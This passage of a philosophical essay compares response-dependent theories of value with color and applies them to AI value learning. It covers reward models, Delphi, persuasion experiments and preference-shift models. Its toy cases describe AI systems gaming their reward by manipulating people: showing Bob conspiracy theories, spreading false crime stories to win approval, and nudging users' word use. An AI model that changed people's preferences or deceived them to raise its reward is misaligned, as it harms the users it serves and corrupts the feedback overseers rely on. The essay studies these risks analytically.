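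Defenders of the comparison can accept most of these differences. McCauley (2007), in *Red, Riotous and Wrong*, stresses that they offer color as an analogy rather than an exact parallel. *Seeing Color, Seeing Emotion, Seeing Moral Value* suggests that seeing an emotion in someone's face is a better analogy. We can try to see a tearful face as happy, and sometimes succeed, just as we can try to see a blunt remark as kind. But trying to see a white table as black is pointless. We also expect people to keep educating their sense of others' feelings, and of right and wrong, throughout their lives.

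Emotion may be a better model of moral perception than color, but it doesn't solve the problem of choosing judges. If two people disagree about whether a woman is sad, they can ask her. If they disagree about whether Jones was to blame for a remark, they can ask Jones's colleague whether it hurt, but the answer won't settle whether Jones was to blame.

### Paint and repetition

Millgram's objection, that we can repaint a thing but not an evil deed, depends on what counts as paint. Green sunglasses change how a tomato looks but leave it red. Paint makes it green by giving it a new surface that reflects light differently, whoever is looking. So the moral counterpart of paint would have to change the act itself, as permission can. Taking a neighbor's ladder without her permission is theft, but with it the same act is borrowing. A flattering story about the theft is more like the sunglasses,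 because it changes only how the act looks.

This reply doesn't remove the difference completely. We can paint a tomato a different color without affecting its taste, its weight or anything else we care about. But we can change the moral quality of a theft only by changing something that gives people a reason to object to it, such as the lack of permission. Theories on which a value merits a response predict this. A purely causal theory does not, because it implies that any lasting change in people's reactions would change the moral quality. Millgram's objection therefore works best against the causal theory, which few philosophers hold.

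McCauley discusses another of Millgram's objections, one closer to annotators' daily experience. A joke that was hilarious the first time isn't funny at the hundredth telling, and we think it appropriate to stop laughing. People's horror also fades with repetition. If values depended on responses as the comparison suggests, it seems that the hundredth holocaust would be less evil than the first.

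McCauley replies that supporters of the analogy rely on virtuous people, whose horror would not fade, and that moral situations don't repeat themselves as jokes do. The second point doesn't hold for an annotator who has read 500 nearly identical threats in one shift. Researchers could measure the fading by including the same threat at the start and end of the shift. They would probably trust the earlier ratings and give the annotator a rest, just as a color laboratory lets an observer's eyes recover after a bright red light. But the measurement shows only that the ratings changed. To know that the earlier ratings are better, researchers need to know that the threat is just as bad at the end of the shift. McCauley's appeal to virtuous people relies on the same kind of knowledge, so it leads back to Wright's problem.

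### Several fitting reactions to one value

A white wall looks darker in a shaded corner than beside the window, but it looks white throughout, an effect called color constancy. Gert (2010), in *Color constancy and the color/value analogy*, argues that values show a similar constancy. Critics of response-dependent theories ask which attitude is the one appropriate attitude toward a given value. Gert answers that they are wrong to assume there is only one.

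After Jones's remark, his colleague may feel hurt, a bystander embarrassed and Jones himself guilty, and all three may be aware of the same insensitivity from different positions. Someone who remembers the remark ten years later may feel almost nothing and still see that it was insensitive. This also suggests a better answer to the objection about repetition, because a reaction can fade without the value changing.

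Annotators who react differently to a case may not disagree about it. If a project records only how upset each person was, a colleague and a bystander will appear to disagree even though they may not. It would be better to also ask each annotator for a verdict and record their relationship to the people involved.

Gert's defense helps less with choosing between judges. If a fourth person is amused by Jones's remark, we have to decide whether amusement is another fitting reaction from a different position or a sign that this person has missed the insensitivity. We can measure the light on the wall in the corner and at the window, but we have no similar way to measure moral positions. Treating constancy as evidence that values are stable features of the world would also be risky, since philosophers disagree about what constancy shows even for color. Cohen argues in *Color Constancy as Counterfactual*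 that it doesn't support the conclusions people often draw from it about the nature of color.

### Giving up the comparison with color

Cuneo finds several of the best-known objections to McDowell's theory inconclusive but rejects it on other grounds. He recommends that people who believe in moral facts treat moral qualities as primary, like shape.

McDowell's talk of merited responses gives him some support. So does *A Sensible Ethics* (2004), which defends the comparison with color but speaks of responses that a thing merits from "appropriately receptive beings". Jones's remark seems to merit disapproval because he was indifferent to his colleagues and could have foreseen the pain it caused. The indifference and the pain were there whether or not anyone disapproved. This suggests that they make the remark insensitive, and that good judges are simply the people who notice them. A defender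 of response-dependence can reply that indifference and pain would not count as reasons to disapprove among creatures with no human feelings, but this isn't obviously true of pain.

If moral qualities are like shape, we can explain what insensitivity is without mentioning suitable judges. We still have to find such judges, and for shape we can check with a ruler whose eye is accurate. Wright doubts that moral facts have effects like this, which don't depend on anyone's moral judgment. In his example, the ice on a pond explains why people believe the pond is frozen, but also why the goldfish gather at the bottom, why someone slips, and why a thermometer on the surface reads zero. The fact that someone has an obligation, he argues, affects the world only through people who appreciate that it exists.

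Wright grants that this argument won't persuade anyone who identifies moral facts with natural ones. If the wrongness of an act consisted in its lowering people's well-being, that wrongness could have many effects that don't depend on moral opinions, such as effects on people's health. Developers could then check annotators' verdicts against measurements of well-being, much as they might use a ruler to check someone's judgments about which shapes are square. But they would first have to decide that well-being is all that matters morally, and many attentive and well-informed annotators would disagree.

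## What happens when the responses change

Even if developers found suitable judges, the judges' responses could change. People's opinions shift when they learn something, get used to something, or are manipulated, and an AI system that talks to them could cause any of these. A theory that ties value to responses therefore has to specify whether people's current responses count or their later ones.

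Yates discusses an imaginary case in which surgeons operate overnight on everyone with normal color vision. Things that used to give people experiences of red now give them experiences of green, and vice versa. Nobody touches the tomatoes or the grass. The question is whether the tomatoes are green the next morning or are still red and only look green.

In the other case, which is Simon Blackburn's, everyone comes to think that cruelty to animals is permissible. Blackburn says that this would do nothing to make it permissible, and "just means that everyone has deteriorated". But if an act is permissible whenever people approve of it, cruelty to animals would have become permissible.

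### The rigid and flexible readings

The response schema is silent about which version of the subjects it refers to. Let w be the situation we are talking about, which may be in the future or imaginary. We can then read the schema in two ways:

**Flexible:** x is F in w if and only if x would produce R in S *as they are in w*, under C.

**Rigid:** x is F in w if and only if x would produce R in S *as they actually are now*, under C.

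Both readings concern x as it is in w, so a tomato that somebody paints green becomes green on either. They give different answers only when the people change:

| Case | Flexible reading | Rigid reading |
|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes after the surgery | They are green | They are red but look green |
| Cruelty after everyone approves of it | It is permissible | It is wrong, and people wrongly approve of it |

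Many philosophers prefer the rigid answer for tomatoes. Yates doesn't share their intuition about color but is less sure about moral values. Very little depends on the answer for color. If the surgeons altered the brain but not the cones, the same lights would still match, the CIE's table would still be accurate, and paint factories could operate as before. People would need some time to sort out their color words, and their children would learn "red" from tomatoes as children do now.

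The flexible answer about cruelty is much harder to accept. Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, calls this the problem of "depraved reactions". If some change in the atmosphere made people approve of torture for fun, a flexible theory would make such torture permissible, which he finds crazy. He suggests that the theory might still be useful for judging people by their own standards. We can also make the theory more plausible by counting only the reactions people would have if they were informed, rational and benevolent. But requiring benevolence is a moral choice, as Crispin Wright would point out.

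The rigid reading lets us say that the people in Blackburn's world are wrong. But if they also use the word "wrong" rigidly, they tie it to their own present responses, and they speak truly when they say that cruelty to animals isn't wrong. Vallentyne notes that on theories like this, moral words work like "here" and "now", so "abortion is wrong" may mean different things at different times. The rigid reading also protects people's present mistakes. A slave owner in 1750 could have used it to conclude that later generations would have deteriorated.

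### Is "good" more like "red" or like "bitter"?

According to Yates, Railton (1998) argues in *Red, Bitter, Good* that "good" works more like "bitter" than like "red". A food can be bitter to one person and sweet to another without either being mistaken.

Railton's example, which Yates simplifies, is set in a future where humans reproduce by cloning and no longer care about biological kinship. Ed is a clone of Ethan, but they grew up apart and don't know they are related. They share a taxi with Bill, whose conversation Ed would find more fulfilling than Ethan's. Should Ed talk to Ethan or to Bill?

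People today may feel that Ed's talking to his lost relative is valuable. On the rigid reading, that feeling determines whether the conversation is valuable, and people in the future have become blind to the value of kinship. Yet it seems better for Ed to talk to Bill. Railton concludes that we should say for whom a thing is good, just as we say to whom a food is bitter. On this view, kinship matters for us but not for people in the future.

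Yates points out that if we apply this to a whole population's moral approval, cruelty to animals is good for any population whose normal members approve of it. But the two cases differ in who is affected. People who stop caring about kinship live with the result themselves, whereas when people stop caring about cruelty, the animals suffer as much as before. Railton has also said that value depends on the creature whose life is going well or badly, and the animals' responses haven't changed.

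So the flexible reading seems most reasonable when a change in people's responses affects only those people. It isn't completely safe even then, because a manipulator could persuade someone to be content with a bad job or a cruel spouse.

Some evaluations seem to change along with people's needs. Klenk and van de Poel (2023), in *Not a Good Fix*, describe the Junkers G.38, a large airplane that carried up to 34 passengers in luxury in the 1930s. Experts at the time thought it was an excellent civil aircraft, while experts today think it was a poor one because it was deafeningly noisy and carried so few people, but they wouldn't say their predecessors were mistaken. Klenk and van de Poel distinguish a change like this, in a value itself, from a change in people's convictions about a value. We can't tell which has happened just by comparing old ratings with new ones, since the ratings change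 in both cases.

### Disagreeing with Twin Earth

If neither reading works for moral values, perhaps values don't depend on responses at all, as Holland (2001) concludes in *Dispositional theories of value meet moral twin earth*. He rejects the flexible reading because it makes moral value vary with people's dispositions. He argues against the rigid reading with a thought experiment, which Yates retells in a slightly altered form.

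Suppose people on Earth judge an act good only if someone does it out of duty, while people on another planet, Twin Earth, judge an act good only if it has good consequences. If people on each planet tie "good" rigidly to their own responses, the word means different things on the two planets. An Earthling who calls an act good and a Twin Earthling who says it isn't good then wouldn't be contradicting each other, just as two people in different cities don't contradict each other when one says "it's raining here" and the other says "it isn't raining here." But they seem to disagree just as much as philosophers on Earth who argue about duty and consequences.

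Mark LeBar replies that the planets must differ in some nonmoral way, such as in the psychological temperament of their inhabitants. If this difference doesn't justify the different judgments, the Twin Earthlings' judgments are unjustified and give us no reason to doubt ours. If it does, creatures with another temperament can have good reasons to approve of different acts, and it would be chauvinistic to insist that our responses settle what is good for them. LeBar also suspects that such examples mislead us because we judge them with our actual responses, although the people in them respond differently.

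Yates finds the reply promising, and it seems to work well for kinship in a world of clones. But to apply it to Blackburn's world, we still have to do the hardest part, which is deciding whether the change in people's temperament justifies their approval of cruelty. Neither the rigid nor the flexible reading provides a way to decide this.

### Whether rigidity makes values objective

Vallentyne thinks the rigid reading gives up more than its supporters realize. Suppose people now disapprove of an act, in the right conditions, if and only if it causes needless suffering. On the rigid reading, an act in any possible situation is wrong if and only if people as they are now would disapprove of it. Wrongness and causing needless suffering then go together in every possible case, whatever the people in those cases feel. Vallentyne treats qualities that necessarily go together as the same quality.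 So wrongness is the same quality as causing needless suffering, and people's disapproval only helped us find it.

He compares this with water, which we first identify as the clear liquid that we drink and that flows in rivers. That liquid turns out to be H2O, and it would still be water if people drank something else. A rigid theory therefore explains how people pick out what they call "wrong", but it is a form of objectivism about wrongness itself.

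His argument explicitly assumes that people's responses follow features of the act, which seems fair. He also counts a long list of features joined by "or" as a single feature. The second assumption may matter a great deal in practice, because moral wrongs are so varied that the combined feature might be just a list of them. A machine would then have little to learn from except the human responses that produced the list.

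The distinction also explains the dilemma that López de Sa posed for McDowell. Mackie said that objective values would have to motivate anyone who recognized them. On the rigid reading, kindness to animals is still good in Blackburn's world but motivates nobody, so the link between value and motivation seems to depend on how people happen to be now. On the flexible reading, the link holds everywhere, but only because what is good changes with the responses of whoever is present.

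McDowell accepts the rigid version and answers that the claim about motivation needs to be rigid too. That claim concerns people as they are now, including their ability to recognize values and respond to reasons. If people lost this ability, no amount of reflection would bring their desires back into line with what is valuable, but that wouldn't count against the claim.

López de Sa (2006) takes the other side. He urges philosophers who don't share the intuitions behind the flexible reading to revise their intuitions, and argues that realism about values, including the kind that identifies values with dispositions, can't account for the link between value and motivation.

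McDowell ties values to merited responses, so his version holds fixed people's ability to respond to reasons, which they can use to correct their own opinions. This makes his view more attractive than a simple rigid theory, but harder to train a machine on, because people's current ratings no longer determine what the machine should learn.

### Three plans for a railway line

The choice between the readings becomes a practical one when a system can change the people it learns from. Suppose an AI system advises a town on what to do with a disused railway line, and residents rate each plan's outcome from 0 to 10:

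| Plan | Rating now | Rating afterward | What changes the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Make it a footpath | 6 | 6 | Nothing |
| B: Build warehouses on it | 2 | 9 | The system sends residents false stories about crime on footpaths |
| C: Seal the tunnel and leave the rest wild | 4 | 8 | Residents learn that a rare species of bat lives in the tunnel |

Plan B is best on the flexible reading, because the people who will live with the warehouses would rate them 9. The rigid reading favors A, because residents now rate it highest. But C looks like the right choice, since residents would prefer it if they knew about the bats. To get this answer we need a rule such as "use the later rating if people changed their minds for a good reason, and the earlier rating otherwise." This rule scores A at 6, B at 2 and C at 8.

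A defender of the rigid reading could say that C still wins if the right conditions include knowing the relevant facts, as Lewis's ideal conditions roughly do, because residents as they are now would give C an 8 if they knew about the bats. They would, but they would also give B a 9 if they heard enough false stories. Whichever reading we use, the result depends on our judgment that the news about the bats improves the residents' conditions and that the stories are interference.

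The judgment is easy here because the stories are false. It would be harder if the system told residents only true things but chose them for their effect, such as mentioning the bats but not the cost of sealing the tunnel. We could ask whether residents would keep their new opinion after finding out how the system had changed their minds. Most people who learned that the crime stories were invented would probably reconsider the warehouses, while those who learned about the bats would have no such reason to. This test resembles Pettit's account of how a community learns to distrust orange lamps. It can fail, because people who have been thoroughly manipulated may be grateful for it.

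### Preferences that a system can influence

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) express this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Researchers often model a system's choices as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to a new state of the world and earns a reward, and the system tries to earn the largest total. Carroll and colleagues add the person's state of mind, θ, to this model. An action can change θ as well as the world, and the same action can earn different rewards depending on which θ is used to evaluate it.

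In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob as he is now rates being shown them at −100. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further exposure at +100. If the system counts Bob's rating at each moment, its total over H steps is

−100 + 100 × (H − 1)

If leaving Bob alone earns 0, turning him into a conspiracy theorist earns the same total after two steps and 100 more after three. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore do it, although Bob objects at the start.

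Counting only Bob's initial ratings, which is close to the rigid reading, avoids this result. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the system will keep him that way. If he later gives up those beliefs on his own, the system will try to restore them. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in.

A system that follows someone's initial preferences may have a reason to change them. For example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. A system that maximizes reward by his initial ratings will encourage him to become a poet and to remain one, even though he would then rate his life at −10 per step.

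Making the system plan less far ahead doesn't reliably help. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in simple cases where a person can switch permanently from one set of preferences to another, a system that counts ratings as they occur will cause the switch if it plans far enough ahead and the switch raises the best long-run average rating. However, a system that plans only one step ahead may recommend clickbait, because people enjoy it at first, even though it makes them trust later recommendations less. Planning further ahead would reveal this loss of trust.

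They compare eight targets for such a system:

| Target | Whose ratings count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Favors making people easier to please |
| Final | The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial | The person at the start | Lock-in, and can still change people |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that path, and can still push them off it |
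| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, but the system must not affect how they develop | Often allows nothing but inaction |
| Myopic | The person now, one step ahead | Clickbait, and a less capable system |
| Privileged | One "correct" version of the person | Somebody has to choose that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often allows nothing but inaction |

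The real-time and final targets are closest to the flexible reading. Carroll and colleagues compare recommendation systems that learn from clicks to the real-time target. They compare standard RLHF for language models to the final target, because annotators rate an answer after reading it, when flattery may already have influenced them.

Their own proposal, ParetoUD, allows a plan only if every version of the person that the system could bring about would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among those plans, it accepts any for which no alternative is better for one version without being worse for another. Suppose residents now would rate doing nothing with the railway line at 3. Plan B fails because they rate it 2. But the residents as they would be if the system deceived them also get a veto, even if it never does. If they would rate the footpath lower than doing nothing, plan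 A fails too. In Bob's case, the only plan that passes is leaving him alone.

These toy examples show what can go wrong, but not how often. They also assume that the system knows exactly how people's preferences change, which a real system would have to learn. Most importantly for response-dependence, we can't tell from the numbers which changes are acceptable. Bob's numbers could also describe a patient who dreads physical therapy until the first session and then wants more, and in that case we might want the system to go ahead.

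### How far AI can move people

A system with a reason to change people's responses also needs the ability to change them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured this ability across four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a stance on a British political issue from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI arguing for it, then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something nonpolitical.

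| Who argued for the stance | Shift in agreement compared with the control group (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching included practice against the AI and a tool that showed what it would have said in their place, but they improved too little to rule out chance. Among people who opposed a stance at the start, 48 percent supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with humans, depending on the group.

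The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of about that length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the size of the shift very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

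This matters for telling plan B from plan C. Participants who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied, and inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with feeling that they had learned a lot. So to separate good changes of mind from bad ones, someone would have to check the claims rather than ask people whether they feel better informed.

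The fourth experiment measured behavior. People talked with an AI or with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

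If we convert these results to the residents' scale, one conversation raises a rating by about 1.3 points out of 10. That is far too little to lift the warehouses from 2 to 9, but it could lift a plan from 5 to 6.3, just above the footpath's rating. Ten months later, the plan's rating would have fallen back to about 5.2. Collecting ratings again after a delay might therefore remove much of a system's influence, though it would also remove the effect of any useful facts that people had forgotten.

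The experiments don't show that AI can change people's basic values. Opinions about policies are easier to measure than values and may be easier to change. The participants had also agreed to take part in a paid study, and each AI had instructions to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would make the effects last or grow, which would matter for an assistant that someone talks to every day.

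### Why color rarely raises the problem

A color classifier usually has no way to change human vision. It takes in a picture and returns a word, and it is normally trained on labels that people gave before it existed. Even a classifier that could argue with its users would have trouble making a tomato look green to them. People can talk each other out of opinions, but most people who saw the dress in the photograph as white and gold kept seeing it that way while others told them they were wrong.

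A color classifier would gain very little by altering people's eyes, because developers typically score it against a fixed set of answers. But a system that gets a reward whenever a user accepts its answer can earn that reward by being right or by changing what the user accepts. If such a system named colors, it might learn to suggest "blue" for every shade of turquoise until users stopped objecting. That would change how they use the word, but they could still see the difference between turquoise and navy.

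Human vision also changes for other reasons, such as the yellowing of the lens with age. Researchers can detect this by repeating the matching experiments and measuring the lights to confirm that the people have changed, not the samples. If everyone's vision changed, paint companies would want a new table based on their customers' new vision, since paint only has to match for the people who will look at it. They would in effect adopt the flexible reading, and nobody would object on moral grounds.

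## How well machines learn values from human reactions

Developers who train chatbots rarely choose between the rigid and flexible readings. They collect whatever reactions they can get and train a reward model on them to score answers that nobody has rated.

### From choices to scores

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to tell a friend that she isn't invited to a wedding. The chatbot writes two answers, a and b, and a rater picks the better one. Raters do the same for many thousands of other requests. The developers then take a language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with a part that outputs a single number, the score r. They train this model so that the answers raters picked tend to score higher than the ones raters rejected.

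Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952. The probability that a person will pick a over b is

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

If a and b have equal scores, the formula predicts an even split. If a scores 1 point more than b, it predicts that 73 percent of people will pick a. A gap of 2 points raises that to 88 percent, and a gap of 3 raises it to 95 percent.

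Training reduces a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the model scores a 1 point above b, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater picks a and 1.31 when the rater picks b. If 73 of 100 raters pick a, a gap of about 1 point gives the smallest total penalty, so a well-trained model reproduces the split.

This formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 points to every answer's score changes none of its predictions. A high score therefore means only that people would probably pick that answer over one with a lower score, and both answers might be terrible.

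The gap also reflects how reliably people choose, not how much they care. Suppose 60 raters find option a slightly better, while 40 find it deeply offensive and pick option b. The best-fitting gap is ln(60/40), or about 0.4 points in favor of a, the same as if nobody felt strongly. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that when raters have different standards and the data don't record those standards, this training works like a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how many comparisons they win. Developers who use the standard formula have therefore chosen a way to combine people's reactions, whether or not they meant to.

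The simplest use of the scores is best-of-N selection. The chatbot writes N answers, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees the winner. In reinforcement learning, the developers instead adjust the chatbot itself to maximize roughly

average score − β × (distance from the original chatbot)

The distance measures how much the chatbot's probabilities for different outputs have changed. Developers subtract it because the reward model learned from ordinary answers and may score strange ones very inaccurately. Malik and colleagues set β to 0.05 in their main experiments.

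### Predicting which answer people will pick

Malik and colleagues' test contains 1,865 requests. For most, a reward model has to give its highest score to the one good answer among four, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. The best model in their results averaged 84.1 percent. It scored 98 percent when the wrong answers were off topic and 97 percent on whether to comply with possibly harmful requests, but only 66 percent on whether an answer followed a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter u.

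Most of this test has little to do with human reactions. A program can check for the letter u, and the math questions have correct answers. Only the section on harmful requests depends much on what a chatbot ought to do. Malik and colleagues kept that section conservative where users might disagree, so the 97 percent is a score on fairly clear cases.

Reward models do worse at predicting people's actual choices between two answers, where guessing would be right half the time. The best model Wang and colleagues compared matched human choices 70.6 percent of the time on a large benchmark. In *DualEval* (2026), a company's private reward model identified the answer people preferred in 74 percent of general conversations and 88 percent of math conversations, while a public one did so in 60 and 71 percent. These figures exclude ties. Predicting a particular person's preferences is also hard. In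 *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), no model exceeded 76 percent in any subject area.

These scores look better when compared with how often people agree with each other. Wang and colleagues cite agreement of about 63 percent between annotators of an older set of chatbot comparisons from Anthropic. If every pair of answers divided people in the same proportion, that level of agreement would mean a split of about 75 to 25. Even a perfect model, which would always pick the majority's favorite, would then match an individual's choice only about 75 percent of the time. The 70.6 percent score comes from different data, but it may not be far below the limit.

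People do better than reward models when one option has a definite flaw. *IsoVRBench* (2026) tests nine reward models on pairs of AI-generated videos, many of which differ in a known way. People beat the best reward model on every kind of pair:

| What was wrong with one video | Best reward model (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The generator used fewer processing steps | 80.5 | 84 |
| It came from a weaker generator | 89.6 | 98 |

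Both differences could be due to chance, since people rated only 45 pairs of each kind. On every other kind of pair, people's lead was too large to be due to chance. When raters instead compared videos from three generators trained for the study, two raters agreed only 59.4 percent of the time.

Chatbot ratings vary in the same way. Wang and colleagues studied a dataset in which several people compared each pair of answers. For 46 percent of the pairs, some raters preferred one answer overall and others preferred the other. But when raters judged only which answer was less harmful, they agreed completely on 87 percent of the pairs. Many of those answers were probably harmless by anyone's standard, so this doesn't mean people agree about hard moral cases.

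Wang and colleagues also built a reward model that gives each answer a spread of possible scores instead of one number. The spread had separate peaks for 63 percent of the answers that got both low and high ratings, compared with 38 percent of the answers that raters scored about the same. When the model skipped the 30 percent of pairs it was least certain about, its accuracy rose from 81 to 88 percent for helpfulness and from 74 to 79 percent for harmlessness. So a reward model can learn something about where people disagree, much as a color model can learn where "green" ends and "teal" begins.

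### Predicting moral judgments

The best-known attempt to teach a machine everyday morality is Delphi. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, trained it on 1.7 million judgments by crowdworkers about situations such as helping a friend or speaking loudly in a library. Delphi labels killing a bear "wrong", killing a bear to save a child "okay", and killing a bear to please a child "wrong". It also labels throwing a metal ball dangerous and throwing a meatball rude.

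Delphi matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8 percent of the time on situations it had not seen in training, while GPT-4 matched them 79.5 percent of the time. GPT-4 may have scored lower partly because it had not seen how the labels work, since GPT-3 improved from 60.2 to 82.8 percent when its prompt included examples. Delphi reached 86.9 percent after training on a thousandth of the data, so the underlying language model had probably already learned most of what the task required.

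Whether Delphi's 92.8 percent is a good score depends on how often a second crowdworker would give the same label as the first. If they would agree 97 percent of the time, Delphi makes many avoidable mistakes, but if they would agree 85 percent of the time, it predicts the usual label better than a single crowdworker would.

Jiang and colleagues based their approach on a 1951 proposal by the philosopher John Rawls to look for patterns in many people's judgments about particular cases. They argue that learning from examples leaves less room for the researchers' own values than writing rules would. But the crowdworkers were mostly educated white Americans, and Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi has pervasive biases and limited awareness of other cultures. Rawls later decided that general principles should also correct judgments about cases. Delphi by itself learns only from the judgments,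 and Jiang and colleagues recommend combining them with principles.

Average ratings are easier to predict than single labels. Danica Dillion and colleagues reported in *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023) that GPT-3.5's moral ratings of 464 short scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. As with color, a model can reach a correlation that high and still make mistakes about close cases, especially if the scenarios range from harmless acts to terrible ones.

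Moral dilemmas are designed to be close cases. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, compared several language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. When self-interest conflicted with the greater good, the models gave more altruistic answers than people did. When breaking a moral rule would have better consequences, the models usually endorsed doing nothing. People also show omission bias, the tendency to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful failures to act, but it was stronger in the models.

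In a second study, with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues found the same omission bias. They also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", a bias people didn't share. Those models' advice therefore depended on how the question was phrased. A model might answer "no" to "Should the nurse report the mistake?" and "no" again to "Should the nurse keep quiet about the mistake?" According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, both biases remained strong in more realistic situations, where people showed neither.

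A test that asks each question in only one form can miss this problem. A model that tends to answer "no" will score well on questions to which most people also answer "no".

### A value or whatever accompanied it

A model can also predict people's choices for the wrong reason. Suppose someone keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain a treatment, and all of them happen to be family doctors. The model might learn that she values clear explanations or that she likes family doctors, and either would fit her past choices equally well.

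*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model predicts a user's choices from the user's values or from the style of the options. The test gives the model 4, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user. In one version, the user always picks an option that avoids harm and uses formal language over one that is fair and uses informal language. The test then swaps the styles, and the model has to predict whether the user will pick the informal option that avoids harm or the formal one that is fair. The benchmark's generalization rate is the share of predictions that follow the value instead of the style. Guessing would give a rate of 0.5.

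The test uses eleven values, including justice, tradition and the duty to correct past errors. They count as deep because, on reflection, people want to want them, which is close to what Lewis meant by valuing. The surface features are preferences, such as for formal or informal address. Ashkinaze and colleagues had crowdworkers rate candidate features, then kept those that seemed shallow, didn't favor either option and applied in many settings.

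Across nine models and 104,725 answers, the models followed the deeper value at an overall rate of 0.30, and every model was below 0.5. Giving them 40 examples instead of 4 made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Among the values, tradition had the highest rate, at 0.51. Telling the models to follow the deeper value raised the overall rate only to 0.33. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25, apparently because they often focused on surface features in their reasoning.

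A low rate isn't necessarily an error, because the examples fit both explanations equally well, and some people do care a lot about formality. The result with explicit instructions is more worrying, because those instructions specified which explanation to use. The models did well when the prompt named the values behind the options, so they seem to have trouble identifying which value the user's choices have in common.

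We don't know how well people would do at the models' task. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' checks, people predicted the user's choice correctly 91 percent of the time, but they had already learned which value the user preferred, which made their task easier. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and they learned from examples in a prompt, whereas a reward model learns by training on much more data.

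Developers can easily separate a color from whatever accompanies it. If every red cup in the training photographs has a handle, they can photograph a red cup without one. It is much harder to find real choices in which a kind answer isn't also longer, politer or better written than the alternative.

### Machines that group actions differently from people

An earlier study measured what happens when a machine and a person disagree about which actions are alike. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) describes an imaginary robot that steals some candy and gets a penalty from its owner. We want the robot to conclude that it shouldn't steal other things either, such as a bicycle, without having to try stealing them. Whether it does depends on how similar it considers stealing candy and stealing a bicycle.

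In the simplest case they analyze, the machine has ratings for two actions and predicts the rating of a third:

prediction = g × (y₁ + y₂) / (1 + p)

Here y₁ and y₂ are the two ratings, p is the similarity between the rated actions, and g is the similarity between the new action and each of them. Suppose the owner rated the two thefts −2 and −3, where 0 is neutral, and would put p at 0.6 and g at 0.7. The prediction for the third theft is then 0.7 × (−5) / 1.6, or about −2.2. A machine that sets g to only 0.3 predicts −0.9 and may treat the third theft as hardly worth avoiding. With g correct but p set to 0.2, an equally large error, it predicts −2.9, which is closer to −2.2. So mistakes about how new cases resemble old ones matter most, and rating more of the old cases won't reveal them.

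Wynn and colleagues then ran simulations in which a program repeatedly chose one of ten actions, drawn from a set of 50, and received feedback based on people's moral ratings. They fixed the program's similarity judgments so that it could learn only the ratings. Programs whose similarity judgments were closer to people's took fewer harmful actions while learning and did better on new actions. The same held for ten aspects of value, including honesty and fairness. Choosing from a short list is much simpler than what a chatbot does, and Wynn and colleagues do not claim that humanlike similarity judgments are enough, only that they help.

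### Searching for the highest score

So far the reward model has scored answers that somebody else chose. In use, a search looks for the answers the model scores highest, and those scores are more likely than others to be too high.

Suppose each answer's score is its true value plus an error:

score = value + error

Suppose also that value and error are independent, and that each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The averages for the highest-scoring answer are then:

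| Number of answers searched | Winner's score | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

Value and error vary by the same amount, so on average each contributes half of a high score. The highest-scoring of 1,000 answers scores about 4.6 on average but is worth only about 2.3. If we could choose by true value, we would get an answer worth about 3.2. Choosing by score is still much better than choosing at random, which would give an average value of 0, and the average value of the chosen answer keeps rising as we search more answers.

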